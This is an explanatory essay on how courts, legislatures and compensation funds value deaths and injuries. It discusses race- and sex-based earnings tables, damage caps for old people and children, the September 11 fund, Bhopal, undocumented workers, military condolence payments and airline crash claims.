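For disabled people, some experts use work-life tables that differ by type of disability. *Is Race- and Sex-Based Targeting Efficient* (Avraham, 2015) describes a dispute over one widely known set. The economist Thomas Ireland argues that the government surveys behind those tables were never meant to measure permanent disability, and that knowing only that someone is "disabled" is little help in predicting how long a person with a particular injury will work.

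Such a table can raise the award when an accident disables a healthy worker, because a short work-life expectancy for disabled people makes the loss look larger. The same figure can lower the award when an accident kills someone who was already disabled. If a disabled person had no job and relied on relatives for care, the family may have almost no economic loss that a court would recognize. Most of the claim would then be for lost companionship, which caps and some statutes restrict.

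### Tables that differ by sex and race

Two victims with the same job and salary can also receive different valuations. PropertyCasualty360's *It's Hard to Have a Discussion About This* (2022) describes a hypothetical 30-year-old fast-food manager who earns $60,000 a year and is killed by a drunk driver. His lost earnings are estimated at $2,069,865 if he is a white man, 24 percent more than the $1,666,297 estimated if he is a Black man.

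The difference comes from the statistical tables that experts use to project a career, and Avraham describes three kinds. Life expectancy tables mainly affect future medical costs and pain, so they matter more for injuries than for deaths. Work-life tables affect the number of years of lost pay. Wage tables provide the annual income when the victim has no useful earnings record. All three come in versions separated by sex, and some are also separated by race.

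To show the effect of work-life tables alone, Avraham compares a white boy and a Black girl who suffer the same injury at 16. He assumes both would have reached the same level of education and earned $25,000 a year. The boy receives $302,500 more, because the table gives him about 12 more years of work. Avraham calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He doesn't discount the sum to present value, and the table dates from 1986, so the figure is better evidence of how the method works than of what a court would award today.

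The gap grows when courts also use wage tables. Engstrom and Rabin cite a 2016 *Washington Post* analysis of two 20-year-olds, a Black woman and a white man, with the same education and the same injury. She would recover $1.24 million for lost future wages, and he would recover $2.28 million.

Many experts have used these tables. Engstrom and Rabin report that in a 2009 survey of forensic economists, 44 percent said they would consider race when projecting an injured child's earnings, and 92 percent said they would consider sex. Cahill and colleagues dispute the second figure. They find that 44.8 percent of respondents would use both race and sex, 42.4 percent only sex and 0.6 percent only race, so about 87 percent would still use sex. *Reconsidering the Use of Race-Based Norms in Estimating Future Earnings Capacity*, a more recent article, finds that race-based earnings data remain in use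 across most of the United States.

The tables' effect on verdicts is harder to determine, because juries can ignore an expert. Avraham cites a RAND study of 9,000 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, between 1959 and 1979, in which Black plaintiffs received about three quarters as much as comparable white plaintiffs. The study is old, and he considers the evidence on race limited and mixed.

In experiments with mock wrongful death trials, jurors awarded substantially more for men than for women. They reported considering pay rises, inflation and investment returns when the victim was a man, but often just picked a number that seemed fair when the victim was a woman. Some of the gap may therefore come from jurors' own assumptions, which changing the tables would not fix.

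### Are the tables accurate, and does accuracy justify them?

Defenders of the tables argue that damages should match the loss as closely as possible. If women and Black people earn less on average, they say, the cause lies in society, and a tort case is the wrong place to correct it. Federal prosecutors made this argument too in *United States v. Bedonie*, a 2004 criminal case about restitution for two Native American victims, telling the court that data on race and sex reflected "economic reality". The expert who calculated the losses had prepared thousands of such analyses and testified that nobody had ever asked him for a wrongful death estimate that ignored race and sex. The judge asked him for neutral figures and used them.

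Critics question whether tables of group averages can accurately predict a young victim's earnings, because the tables describe how people work and earn at one point in time, while the victim's career would have lasted for decades. In 1987, a federal judge in Rhode Island refused to cut a girl's damages by 40 percent on the basis of women's work patterns, because he doubted that these patterns would hold in the twenty-first century. Cahill and colleagues reply that experts typically project a child's earnings from current data. That addresses the complaint about old data, but the experts still assume that today's gaps will last for the victim's whole career.

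Another objection is constitutional. Martha Chamallas and Jennifer Wriggins, law professors who wrote *The Measure of Injury* (2010), have long argued that a court endorses racial statistics when it admits them as evidence. The court's endorsement matters because the constitutional guarantee of equal protection restricts only the government. Opponents answer that the expert who presents the statistics is a private person whose testimony the jury may reject. Yuracko and Avraham also conclude in *Valuing black lives* that race-based tables are unconstitutional. Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, reached the same conclusion in decisions in 2008 and 2015, but Owens finds that other courts have continued to allow the tables.

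Avraham and Yuracko (2017), in *Torts and Discrimination*, also object that the tables encourage potential injurers to shift risks toward women and minorities. In an earlier draft, Avraham imagines a bus company that serves separate schools for boys and girls in white and Black neighborhoods. The company can lower its expected damages, without preventing any accidents, by giving the white boys its best drivers and newest buses.

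An economist might defend this outcome because it directs protection to where financial losses are largest. Avraham answers that precise awards are useful only if they lead to better precautions. Here they mainly give companies a reason to find out who their potential victims are and save money by shifting the danger onto people whose deaths would cost less in damages.

This is a strong argument, and it applies to more than the tables. Blended tables, which average everyone together, would remove the bus company's incentive because schoolchildren have no earnings of their own. They would help adults much less, because adults' own salaries would still make it cheaper to move danger from Porat's rich neighborhood to his poor one.

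### What the new laws change

Several states now restrict the tables. In 1997, North Carolina adopted a life expectancy table that blends sex and race. The Oregon Legislature's *HB 4008* (2018) makes projections of future earnings inadmissible if they take account of the plaintiff's race or ethnicity, but still allows projections based on sex. It predates California's 2019 law, which people often describe as the first to ban race-based earnings projections.

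California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 41* (2019) also covers sex. Since January 2020, it has barred anyone from reducing an estimate of lost earnings in a Californian injury or death case because of race, ethnicity or gender. New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Prohibiting discrimination in calculation of certain damages* (2021) is broader. It adds gender identity and sexual orientation, and it prevents a court from relying on statistical tables alone unless all parties agree. A bill with similar aims has failed repeatedly in Congress since 2016.

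California's law bans a "reduced" estimate without specifying what it should be compared with. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of men and women, and the men earn $70,000 on average and the women $50,000. Using the combined average of $60,000 raises the estimate for a woman but lowers it for a man, who could complain that his damages were reduced because of his sex. Using $70,000 for everyone would avoid this but would exceed the average loss. *How Has Civil Code 3361 Impacted Economic Damages*, by J.S. Held, a firm that calculates such losses, also warns that the wording is less simple than it looks.

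Blending can hurt some of the people it is meant to help. Cahill and colleagues simulated children's lifetime earnings for thousands of combinations of family background, with and without race, ethnicity and sex. Leaving out those three traits lowered the projected earnings of some members of protected groups, mainly girls. The combinations weren't weighted to match the American population, so the results show that such losses can happen but not how common they are. The results also don't settle whether women or minorities would gain as a group, though the researchers accept that they might.

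None of these laws equalizes awards between people with different incomes. Under California's law, a court can still use a victim's actual salary, even if discrimination helped keep it low. In the worked example, the woman's lost earnings would still be worth four times as much if she had a job as if she didn't. California's ban also doesn't mention disability.

Experience in Israel suggests that disparities can persist after a ban on group-based statistics, even between people with the same pay. In a 2005 case about an injured girl, *Migdal Insurance v. Rim Abu Hanna*, Israel's Supreme Court moved away from using such statistics. One of its judges later explained that damages for lost earning power should put an injured person where she would have been in the future, rather than where her ancestors were. Yet *Disparities on the Basis of Nationality, Ethnicity, and Gender*, a study of compensation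 for road accidents, found that Israeli courts still tend to estimate lower future earnings for women, Arabs and Mizrahi Jews, whose families came from the Middle East and North Africa, than for Ashkenazi Jewish men, whose families came from Europe. The study held occupation and earnings at the time of the accident constant. Changing the tables does not guarantee equal awards, because courts still have to predict each person's career.

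### The September 11 fund

The September 11 Victim Compensation Fund applied this method to thousands of deaths. Congress created it in September 2001 as an alternative to lawsuits, and the attorney general appointed Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer, to run it. Families who filed a claim gave up the right to sue for damages. In return, they didn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. Ninety-seven percent of the families of people who died took part, and the fund paid for 2,880 deaths.

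Feinberg's staff started with each victim's income, usually averaged over 1998 to 2001. They subtracted taxes and the victim's own consumption, projected the rest over a working life and discounted it. For children, students and people who had just started work, they generally used the average American income, which was $32,864 in 2000. For homemakers and retired people, they used the cost of replacing household services.

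Several rules made the awards more equal than ordinary tort law would have done:

- Everyone received the work-life expectancy and wage growth of men, which were higher than those of women.
- The staff scaled down low earners' consumption so that it couldn't wipe out an award.
- Years of low pay because of a layoff, maternity leave or care for a sick relative generally didn't count against the victim.
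- The standard calculation ignored income above $231,000, the 98th percentile, though families could ask for an exception.
- Each death carried the same noneconomic award of $250,000, plus $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependent.

Feinberg and colleagues say they made the noneconomic awards uniform because they could not justify deciding that one victim or family had suffered more than another.

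Awards from the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million, with an average of $2,082,128 and a median of $1,677,633, according to the fund's *Compensation for Deceased Victims* (2005). The highest award for a victim aged 35 or under who earned up to $50,000 was $3.2 million. The $7.1 million award went to the family of someone who earned more than $200,000.

Income explains only part of the 28-fold difference between the largest and smallest awards. The law required the fund to deduct life insurance and certain other payments that a family received because of the death, and these deductions removed about 29 percent of the losses it calculated for deaths. The lowest award was $250,000 in every income group, so some families of high earners received no more than the poorest claimants did.

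Relatives of very high earners wanted the fund to assume that those incomes would have continued, while other families found the larger awards insulting to the people they had lost. According to CBS News, families of emergency workers complained that the survivors of financial executives received more. Feinberg eventually concluded that Congress should pay every family the same amount if it ever created another such program.

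A flat payment is easier to defend for a public fund than for a court. A widow with three children and a mortgage may have lost $3 million in expected support, and a flat award of $1 million would cover only a third of that. Unlike damages that a company expects to pay, the fund's unequal awards gave nobody a reason to protect some people less than others, because the Treasury paid them after the deaths.

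## What is paid for the deaths of old people and children?

Retired people and young children usually have no wages for a court to replace, so what their families receive depends mostly on how the law treats grief, pain and lost companionship. That varies from state to state and can depend on whether a doctor or a driver caused the death.

### Caps and old people

In the earlier worked example, a cap removed most of the award for a retired woman, whose family had lost only $37,000 in household help. Finley (2004), in *The Hidden Victims of Tort Reform*, adds that old people who survive an injury can claim fewer years of future medical costs, so their awards also tend to be mostly noneconomic.

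It seems to follow that caps must hurt old people most, but the arithmetic is less simple. If a jury awards *E* in economic damages and *N* in noneconomic damages, and the cap *C* is lower than *N*, the family loses this fraction of the award:

*(N − C) / (E + N)*

The cap removes a larger fraction of the award when *E* is small, but a smaller fraction when *N* is small, because less of the award then lies above the cap. Suppose the cap is $250,000 and the economic loss is $50,000. A family with $500,000 in noneconomic damages loses 45 percent of its award, while a family with $300,000 loses 14 percent. The effect on old people therefore depends on how much juries give them for pain and grief before the cap applies.

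Finley selected California medical malpractice verdicts from 1992 to 2002 in which the jury awarded more than $250,000 in noneconomic damages, the cap at that time, and calculated what remained after the cap was applied. The first two groups in the table overlap because some of the old patients died.

| Group | Verdicts | Average award | Noneconomic share | Average after cap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
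| Patients over 65 or retired (deaths and injuries) | 18 | $803,000 | 66% | $525,000 | 35% |
| Adults who died | 25 | $1,234,000 | 61% | $734,000 | 41% |
| Babies and children who died | 8 | $1,394,000 | 98% | $282,000 | 80% |
| Babies and children who survived | 21 | $8,640,000 | 14% | $7,669,000 | 11% |

Finley concludes that caps on noneconomic damages especially disadvantage women, old people and the parents of dead children. Her averages support this for children but not for old people. The cap removed 35 percent of old patients' awards, compared with 40 percent for men and 48 percent for women in her main sample of adults. Juries gave old patients about half as much in noneconomic damages as they gave men in general, so less of their money was above the cap. For the seven old men, most of whom died, noneconomic damages made up 87 percent of the average award and the cap removed 42 percent,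 but seven verdicts are too few to support a conclusion. All these percentages cover only awards large enough for the cap to reduce.

Texas provides a much larger sample. *How Do the Elderly Fare in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Paik, Black and colleagues, 2012) compared payments there to patients aged 65 and over with payments to younger adults from 1988 to 2009. An earlier draft (Paik, Black and colleagues, 2010), with data up to 2007, covered 15,173 paid claims for deaths and injuries, excluding small payments and claims against nursing homes. Since September 2003, Texas has capped noneconomic damages in new malpractice suits at $250,000 against doctors, with up to $500,000 more if hospitals or other institutions are also liable.

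Old patients received $190,000 on average and younger adults $275,000, both in 1988 dollars. The medians were closer, at $109,000 and $125,000, because only two of the 200 largest payments went to old patients. Old patients accounted for 36 percent of hospital days, but only 16 percent of the claims and 10 percent of the money.

In the cases that plaintiffs won at trial, economic damages made up 36 percent of the money paid to old patients and 71 percent of the money paid to younger adults, so the cap would be expected to affect old people more. The draft found little evidence of a different effect on old people overall, although claims by people aged 85 and over fell more steeply than those of other age groups. The published paper, which had two more years of data, concluded that the reform had reduced payments to old people disproportionately.

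Total payments fell by nearly the same percentage for old people as for other adults. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *The Disparate Impact of "Tort Reform" on the Elderly, the Unemployed*, an advocacy group's summary of a later book by members of the same team, gives a fall of 80 percent for old people and 78 percent for other adults between 2003 and 2009. According to The Texas Lawbook, old people's share of all payments to adults rose from less than 5 percent in 1990 to 14 percent in 2003, then slipped to 12 percent by 2009. A study of California verdicts that Paik and colleagues cite found that the state's cap affected old and younger plaintiffs similarly. Caps clearly reduce old people's awards a great deal, but there is only weak evidence that they take a much larger share from old people than from other adults.

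The effect is much clearer for children who die. Before the cap, Finley's juries awarded slightly more for a child's death than for an adult's, but after it a child's death brought only 38 percent as much as an adult's. She had only eight such verdicts, but the formula gives a similar result for almost any young child, because *E* is close to zero. In the table, a hospital paid about one twenty-seventh as much for an error that killed a child as for one that the child survived, because survivors often needed expensive care for life. A hospital that considered only its payments would therefore treat the fatal error as the less serious one. California began raising its cap in 2023, so the same verdicts would lose less today.

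### Florida's rule for adult children and their parents

Florida generally lets families seek noneconomic damages for a wrongful death, but section 768.21(8) of its statutes makes an exception for medical malpractice. Since 1990, this rule has barred people aged 25 or over from recovering noneconomic damages for a parent's death, and parents from recovering them for the death of a child aged 25 or over (Insurance Journal, 2025).

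Florida has a statute that opponents call the "free kill" law. If a surgeon there carelessly kills an 80-year-old widow who had no earnings and whose children are in their fifties, the children can't claim for their grief, so little can be claimed except bills. If her husband were alive, he could claim for his own loss. A hospital's expected payment for the same mistake therefore depends partly on whether the patient is married.

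Whether families can recover noneconomic damages can also depend on the cause of death. Representative Dana Trabulsy, who sponsored a bill to repeal the exception, asked at a hearing how it could be just for families to recover these damages after a car accident but not after malpractice. WUSF's *Florida lawmakers revive push to allow families to sue* (2025) describes the hearing, where Cindy Jenkins told lawmakers that her daughter had died shortly after turning 25. The rule would not have stopped Jenkins from claiming if her daughter had died before that birthday.

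In 2025, both chambers of the legislature passed House Bill 6017, which would have repealed the exception. The Senate vote was 33 to 4. Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed the bill, warning that it would open the "flood gates" to litigation. Trabulsy filed the same proposal again that September as House Bill 6003. The House passed it, but it and the matching Senate bill died in committee in the Senate on March 13, 2026 (Florida Senate, 2026).

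### From a child's services to a child's company

The early wrongful death statutes allowed damages only for pecuniary loss, meaning loss with a money value. For a child, courts estimated the value of the work or wages the parents would have received until the child grew up, then subtracted the cost of raising the child. The result could be positive when children worked on farms or in factories, but it rarely is now.

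Suppose a nine-year-old girl dies. Until she was 18, she would have done $1,000 worth of chores a year, and her food, clothes and other expenses would have cost her parents $12,000 a year. Under the old rule, her parents have no financial loss, because the $108,000 they save in expenses is more than the $9,000 they lose in services.

The public condemned courts that limited awards in this way, as the sociologist Viviana Zelizer recounts in *Pricing the Priceless Child*, and some judges looked for a way around the rule. In *Green v. Bittner*, a 1980 New Jersey case, a jury held a driver responsible for a high school student's death but awarded her family nothing. The state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial on damages. It still required a financial loss but defined the term more broadly, so parents could claim for the companionship and advice a child might have given them as they grew old.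 Jurors were to value this help at what a stranger would charge for it.

Other states went further and let parents recover for the loss of the relationship. In the California verdicts that Finley studied, noneconomic damages made up 98 percent of the average award for a child's death. But Williams (2016) notes in *Dead Children* that jury instructions, including California's, still require jurors to subtract what parents saved by not raising the child.

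### New York and the Grieving Families Act

New York still has the pecuniary rule it adopted in 1847. Barclay Damon's *NYS Governor Hochul Vetoes Proposed Grieving Families Act* (2023) explains that relatives can recover only their financial losses. Neither their claim nor the estate's covers the family's grief. If a driver kills a toddler instantly, the parents may have little to claim apart from funeral costs. Only a few other states are so restrictive.

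The state legislature has tried to change this four times with the Grieving Families Act. The first version would have allowed damages for grief, anguish and lost companionship, and let more relatives claim. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed exempting medical malpractice, among other changes. Insurance Journal's *New York Gov. Hochul Vetoes Wrongful Death Damages Bill* (2023) reports that the sponsors refused her changes and she vetoed the bill.

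Governor Hochul vetoed a second version in December 2023. She favored changing the law but feared the bill would raise insurance premiums and hurt public hospitals financially, according to *New York governor vetoes change to wrongful death statute* (Khan, 2023). She then vetoed a third version, and a fourth on December 5, 2025. As of June 2026, lawmakers had not sent her a fifth, and the 1847 rule was still in force (JTNY Law, 2026).

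Hochul's concern about cost is reasonable, because insurers would pass the cost of larger awards on to hospitals, drivers and other customers. But higher premiums are also how liability makes people pay for the deaths their activities cause. If New York's awards leave out most of what parents lose, today's premiums are low partly because families bear that loss themselves.

### The fixed award in England and Wales

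In England and Wales, the law compensates grief with a fixed sum. Under the Fatal Accidents Act 1976, a small group of relatives can claim a bereavement award, which the government raised to £15,120 for deaths from May 2020. They are mainly spouses, civil partners, partners who had lived with the victim for at least two years, and parents of an unmarried child under 18.

The bereavement award is the same for a banker's wife and a cleaner's wife, and for a baby and a teenager. Age still matters because adult children can't claim the award for a parent, so the death of an old widow usually brings none. Relatives who depended on the victim can also claim lost financial support, which varies with income as it does in the United States.

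### Very large awards

American juries have no such tariff, and some of their awards to children and old people are very large. Sharkey (2018) describes a 2003 California malpractice case in which a jury awarded $70.9 million to a nine-year-old boy who had survived. The state's cap limits only noneconomic damages, so it did not prevent the verdict.

In a Maryland case that Finley describes, a nursing aide put an old woman's feet in scalding water for 30 minutes. The woman needed skin grafts and spent three months in the hospital. The jury awarded more than $2.5 million, including $2 million for pain and suffering, but a damages cap then cut the total by 58 percent. Among 13 women who won cases against Florida nursing homes, the average award was about $2.2 million but the median was $234,000, because a few large verdicts made up most of the money.

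This spread affects incentives. A nursing home can't know which injury will lead to a $2 million verdict, so it has a reason to protect every resident. A cap on noneconomic damages weakens that reason most for residents without earnings, whose largest awards consist mainly of noneconomic damages.

### Do people value children's lives more?

Williams argues that tort law undervalues children relative to people's own preferences. He reviews 14 studies that measure how much more people value a child's safety than an adult's. Nine compare what parents pay, or would pay, to protect themselves and to protect their children. The parents valued their children's safety between 1.3 and 2.6 times as highly as their own, with a median of 1.8.

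Three of these nine studies are based on real behavior. In one, covering 6,557 American households, parents' use of health care implied that they valued their children's health 80 percent more than their own. A comparison of mothers' smoking with their own and their children's health put this premium at 58 percent, and a comparison of seat belts with child safety seats put it at 32 percent. The other six are based on hypothetical questions and tend to give higher estimates, which is a reason to treat a ratio of exactly two with some caution.

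In the remaining five studies, people chose for society as a whole. Adults in a Swedish study chose between traffic safety programs that would protect different age groups. They valued a pedestrian aged 5 to 15 about 50 percent more than one aged 25 to 35, and 94 percent more than one aged 45 to 55. In another Swedish study, people considered saving one child equivalent to saving 1.4 people aged 35 to 45, or 3.3 people aged 65 to 75. Americans in a third study valued saving one ten-year-old as much as saving ten people aged 60. Older respondents showed the same pattern. In studies in the Philippines and Bangladesh, people valued children 1.3 to 2.3 times as highly as adults of their parents' age.

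Williams then compares these ratios with what defendants pay. Texas data suggest that they pay about 30 percent less for a child's death than for an adult's. National reports of verdicts and settlements suggest 10 percent less by average and 40 percent less by median. He calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations, and the national figures depend on his assumption that three quarters of the payments were settlements. The California juries Finley studied gave slightly more for children than for adults before the cap, though nowhere near twice as much, and she selected only large awards.

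Paralyzed children receive 20 to 25 percent more compensation than paralyzed adults. Williams attributes this to their longer remaining lives. A five-year-old has about 74 years left and a 35-year-old about 45. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the child's loss is only 21 percent larger, because losses in the distant future get little weight.

Jurors may well share the public's concern for children without showing it in their verdicts. Each jury usually sees one case, so it doesn't have to weigh a child's death against an adult's. It must also follow instructions that direct it toward the family's financial losses.

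Williams concludes from this evidence that, for deterrence, courts should require roughly twice as much care when children are among the people at risk, and should set damages for a child at about twice those for an adult. The higher standard of care follows from the Hand formula, because precautions that cost up to twice as much become reasonable when the loss *L* is twice as large. Courts already demand extra care in some settings, such as school buses, mainly because children are worse at noticing danger, but Williams wants more care even when a child and an adult are equally vulnerable.

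The second conclusion matters because, as Porat's driver illustrates, a strict standard of care does little if the damages for breaching it are low. Legislatures could double children's damages or exempt children from caps. They could keep total liability constant by reducing adults' awards.

One objection is that Americans don't act as if children mattered so much, since public programs for children are often short of money. Williams answers that disputes over these programs are largely about taxes, the size of government and the responsibilities of parents. They have less to do with a truck driver who hasn't slept for 24 hours. Another objection is that the proposal treats people unequally. He replies that everyone is a child once, so extra protection for children moves safety from one part of a life to another. That reply works less well for people who are already adults when the rule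 changes, because they would give up safety as adults without having had the extra protection as children.

Even people who reject a two-to-one ratio can use the studies to measure a valuation distortion. If the public values a child's life twice as highly as an adult's, but damages for a child's death are 30 percent lower, then damages for the child are too low relative to the adult's by a factor of almost three. Suppose a delivery company can pay for one footbridge, beside either a school or an office building, and either bridge would prevent one death for which the company would be liable. The Swedish adults' values make the school bridge worth 50 percent more than one that saves an office worker of about 30, but with the Texas discount, the office bridge saves the company 43 percent more in damages than the school bridge.

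## What is paid for the deaths of foreigners?

A foreign victim's family may receive little for several unrelated reasons. A court may send their claim to a poorer country, or calculate lost earnings from that country's wages. The relatives may have no right to claim because they live abroad. If soldiers killed the victim in combat, the family may have no claim and receive only what the army chooses to give. Air crashes help separate these reasons because one crash can kill people from dozens of countries.

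### Cases sent to the victim's country

When a company from a rich country injures people in a poorer one, the victims often prefer to sue in the company's home country, where damages are higher. The company can ask the court there to dismiss the case under *forum non conveniens* (Latin for "inconvenient court"), a doctrine that lets a court decline a case even when it has the power to hear it (*In Re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1986).

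An American judge first asks whether courts in another country could hear the case. If so, the judge considers where the witnesses and documents are, whose law applies, and which country has the greater interest in the dispute. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno*, a 1981 case about an air crash in Scotland, the US Supreme Court held that less favorable law abroad should ordinarily carry little weight in this decision. It also held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less deference than an American plaintiff's.

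The best-known example is Bhopal, the Indian city where poisonous gas leaked in December 1984 from a pesticide plant run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Victims filed 145 lawsuits in the United States on behalf of about 200,000 people. Judge John Keenan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed them in May 1986. The court was "firmly convinced" that Indian courts were better placed to find the cause and had better access to the information needed to set compensation. In return for the dismissal, Union Carbide had to accept the Indian courts' jurisdiction, according to *United States* (2017), a published note on the case. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 1987 (*In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1987).

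Keenan had substantial reasons, since the plant, most of the witnesses and all the injured people were in India. But the ruling removed any prospect of American damages. *Bhopal in the Federal Courts* (Krishnan, 2020) presents the history as one of Indian victims who failed to get justice in the United States.

A 1985 law gave India's government the power to represent all the Bhopal victims. In February 1989, the government and Union Carbide settled for $470 million, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Additional Compensation for Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victims*. Official records list 5,295 people killed and 568,292 injured, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*. Dow bought Union Carbide in 2001.

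The settlement covered injuries as well as deaths, so it doesn't give a price for one death. Divided equally among all the dead and injured in the official count, it comes to about $820 each. If the entire sum had gone to the families of the dead, each family would have received about $89,000, so the true payment per death must have been well below that.

India's government later asked for another 78.4 billion rupees, or about $952 million, according to DW's *India*. The Supreme Court of India refused in *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023), noting that the government had opposed earlier attempts by private parties to reopen the settlement. Under the 1989 terms, the government has to make up any shortfall, so Indian taxpayers pay for the harm the settlement didn't cover.

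The sum also gives companies little incentive to prevent a disaster. Suppose a $10 million safety system would remove a 1 percent chance of a leak on this scale. If a company expects to pay $470 million after a leak, the system saves it only $4.7 million in expected liability, less than half the system's cost. If the company expected to pay $100,000 for each death and $10,000 for each injury, the total would be about $6.2 billion and the system would save it $62 million.

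*Forum non conveniens* can reduce payments even when no judge applies it. Suppose a family would receive $5 million in an American court and $200,000 at home, and there is a 60 percent chance that the American judge will dismiss the case. The expected value of the family's claim is 0.4 × $5 million + 0.6 × $200,000, or $2.12 million. The family has good reason to accept a settlement of that size, while an American family with the same loss and no risk of dismissal could hold out for $5 million.

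### Migrants and visitors

When a foreigner dies or is injured in a richer country, the dispute is usually about which country's wages to use in calculating lost earnings. A tourist on a two-week visit would have earned her future income at home, so home-country wages accurately measure her family's loss. The harder cases involve people working without legal permission, who may have earned American wages for years and intended to stay, but whom the government could have deported.

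Suppose a roofer is killed with 30 working years left. He earned $40,000 a year in the United States, would have earned $6,000 in his home country, and spent 30 percent of his income on himself. At a 2 percent net discount rate, his family's loss is about $627,000 at American wages and $94,000 at home-country wages. If he would have worked in the United States for ten more years and then gone home, the loss is about $308,000. A court therefore has to guess how long he would have stayed.

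American courts have disagreed about this. In *Rodriguez v. Kline* (1986), a California appeals court held that a plaintiff subject to deportation could recover only what he could have earned in his country of citizenship, unless he had taken steps to correct his status. In *Hoffman Plastic Compounds v. NLRB* (2002), the US Supreme Court refused back pay to an undocumented worker whose employer had illegally fired him for supporting a union. Defendants in injury cases began to cite this labor ruling, arguing that a court should not award wages a worker could not lawfully have earned.

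New Hampshire's Supreme Court partly accepted this argument in *Rosa v. Partners in Progress* (2005). It generally barred undocumented workers from recovering lost American wages but made an exception when the person responsible for employing the worker knew, or should have known, about his status. In *Balbuena v. IDR Realty* (2006), New York's highest court allowed two men injured on construction sites to claim lost American wages, reasoning that limiting such claims would weaken employers' incentive to provide a safe workplace. Jurors could still consider a worker's immigration status when estimating his future earnings.

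The New York court's argument is stronger on deterrence. Like Avraham's bus company, a builder that would owe $94,000 for one roofer's death and $627,000 for another's can save money by giving the first roofer the more dangerous jobs. The New Hampshire exception removes this saving for employers who knowingly hire undocumented workers, but it does less to deter people who had no part in hiring the victim, such as careless drivers.

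California has since replaced the rule in *Rodriguez*. Section 351.2 of its Evidence Code, in force since January 2017, generally keeps evidence of immigration status out of injury and wrongful death cases and prevents the defense from investigating it before trial. Families can therefore make a claim without having to reveal that someone lacks legal status.

### Relatives who live abroad

Relatives abroad have also been unable to claim for the death of someone who lived and worked legally in the United States. In *Maiorano v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad* (1909), an Italian widow sued over her husband's death on a railroad in Pennsylvania. The state's courts had ruled that its wrongful death statute gave no rights to foreign relatives living abroad. The US Supreme Court let that interpretation stand and held that a treaty protecting Italians in the United States didn't help her. A railroad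 could therefore owe nothing for an immigrant worker's death if his wife had stayed in Europe. Pennsylvania's legislature ended the exclusion in 1911.

Washington State kept a narrower restriction for another century. If a victim had no spouse, domestic partner or child, parents and siblings could claim under its main wrongful death statute only if they depended on the victim for support and lived in the United States. Both conditions were hard for a foreign student's parents to meet. In 2015, an amphibious tour vehicle hit a bus carrying international students on a Seattle bridge, and five of the students died. The crash drew attention to the rule, and in 2019 the legislature removed both conditions through Senate Bill 5163.

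Under the old rule, a claim could depend on where the dead person's parents lived, rather than on the dead person's nationality. An American whose parents had retired to Mexico might leave no one entitled to claim, and a foreign student could leave someone entitled if the parents had moved to Seattle. But the rule mainly burdened foreign students and recent immigrants, because they are much more likely to have parents abroad.

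### Payments by the US military

The US military sometimes pays civilians whose relatives its forces have killed. These payments are not damages, because the family has no right to them, no court sets the amount, and the government does not admit legal responsibility by paying. The Foreign Claims Act, which lets the military settle some claims for harm its forces cause abroad, excludes harm from combat.

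In a 2007 report on Iraq and Afghanistan, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, described condolence payments of up to $2,500 for a death, or up to $10,000 in extraordinary cases with a senior officer's approval. Commanders made these payments from a fund that Congress had provided for urgent relief and reconstruction. They could also use their units' operating budgets to make "solatia" payments, which express sympathy in line with local custom. Congress later created a separate legal basis for such payments in section 1213 of the defense authorization act for 2020, which initially allowed a total of up to $3 million a year.

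Tort law played no part in setting the $2,500 payment, so comparing it with a jury award does not show that American tort law values an Afghan life at a thousandth of an American one. An AI system trained on a list of payments for deaths could learn that false valuation if nobody separated gifts from damages.

### The Montreal Convention

The *Montreal Convention* (1999), a treaty with 140 member states, makes an airline liable if an accident on board an international flight kills a passenger. The family doesn't have to prove that the airline was negligent. Up to a threshold, the airline can't exclude or limit its liability, though it can reduce a payment if the passenger was partly at fault. Above the threshold, it can avoid paying more by proving that it wasn't negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame.

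The threshold was originally 100,000 Special Drawing Rights, a unit based on several currencies. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, raised it to 151,880, effective December 28, 2024. That was about $202,500 when ICAO announced the change. A family can receive more than this figure, although ICAO calls it a limit, and may receive less, because the family still has to prove its loss.

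The treaty applies the same rules of fault to every passenger, but national law determines which relatives may sue and how much a life is worth. The treaty does forbid punitive damages. Families can sue where the airline is based, where it sold the ticket through its own place of business, or at the destination. They can also sue in the country where the passenger permanently lived, if the airline flies there and does business from premises there.

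This last option can affect passengers on the same flight differently. Suppose an airline based in Ethiopia also flies to Chicago and has an office there. If one of its planes crashes on the way to Nairobi, the family of a passenger who lived in Chicago can sue the airline in the United States. The family of a Nairobi resident who bought a ticket in Kenya generally can't. The two families have the same rights under the treaty but could receive very different sums. They may also sue the manufacturer, whose liability the treaty doesn't govern.

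### The 737 MAX crashes

Families did this after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing all 157. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor.

The Lion Air flight was domestic, so Indonesian law set the airline's basic payment. Within weeks, the airline offered families 1.3 billion rupiah, or $91,600, roughly the legal minimum. Star Tribune's *Victims' families pressed to sign deal* reports that to receive it, families had to promise not to sue the airline, its insurers or Boeing, although Indonesian law let them accept the money and still sue. A family that signed could give up a much larger claim in exchange for money it was already owed.

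Other families sued Boeing in Chicago, where it then had its headquarters. Rucinski and Damiana (2019), in *Boeing settles first Lion Air lawsuits for at least $1.2 million apiece*, cited three unnamed people familiar with the talks, who put the payment at $1.2 million or more for a single victim without dependents and $2 million to $3 million for a married victim with one to three children. A lawyer for some of the families had settled claims from earlier Indonesian crashes for about $500,000 or $600,000. His fee would be a third of the new settlements.

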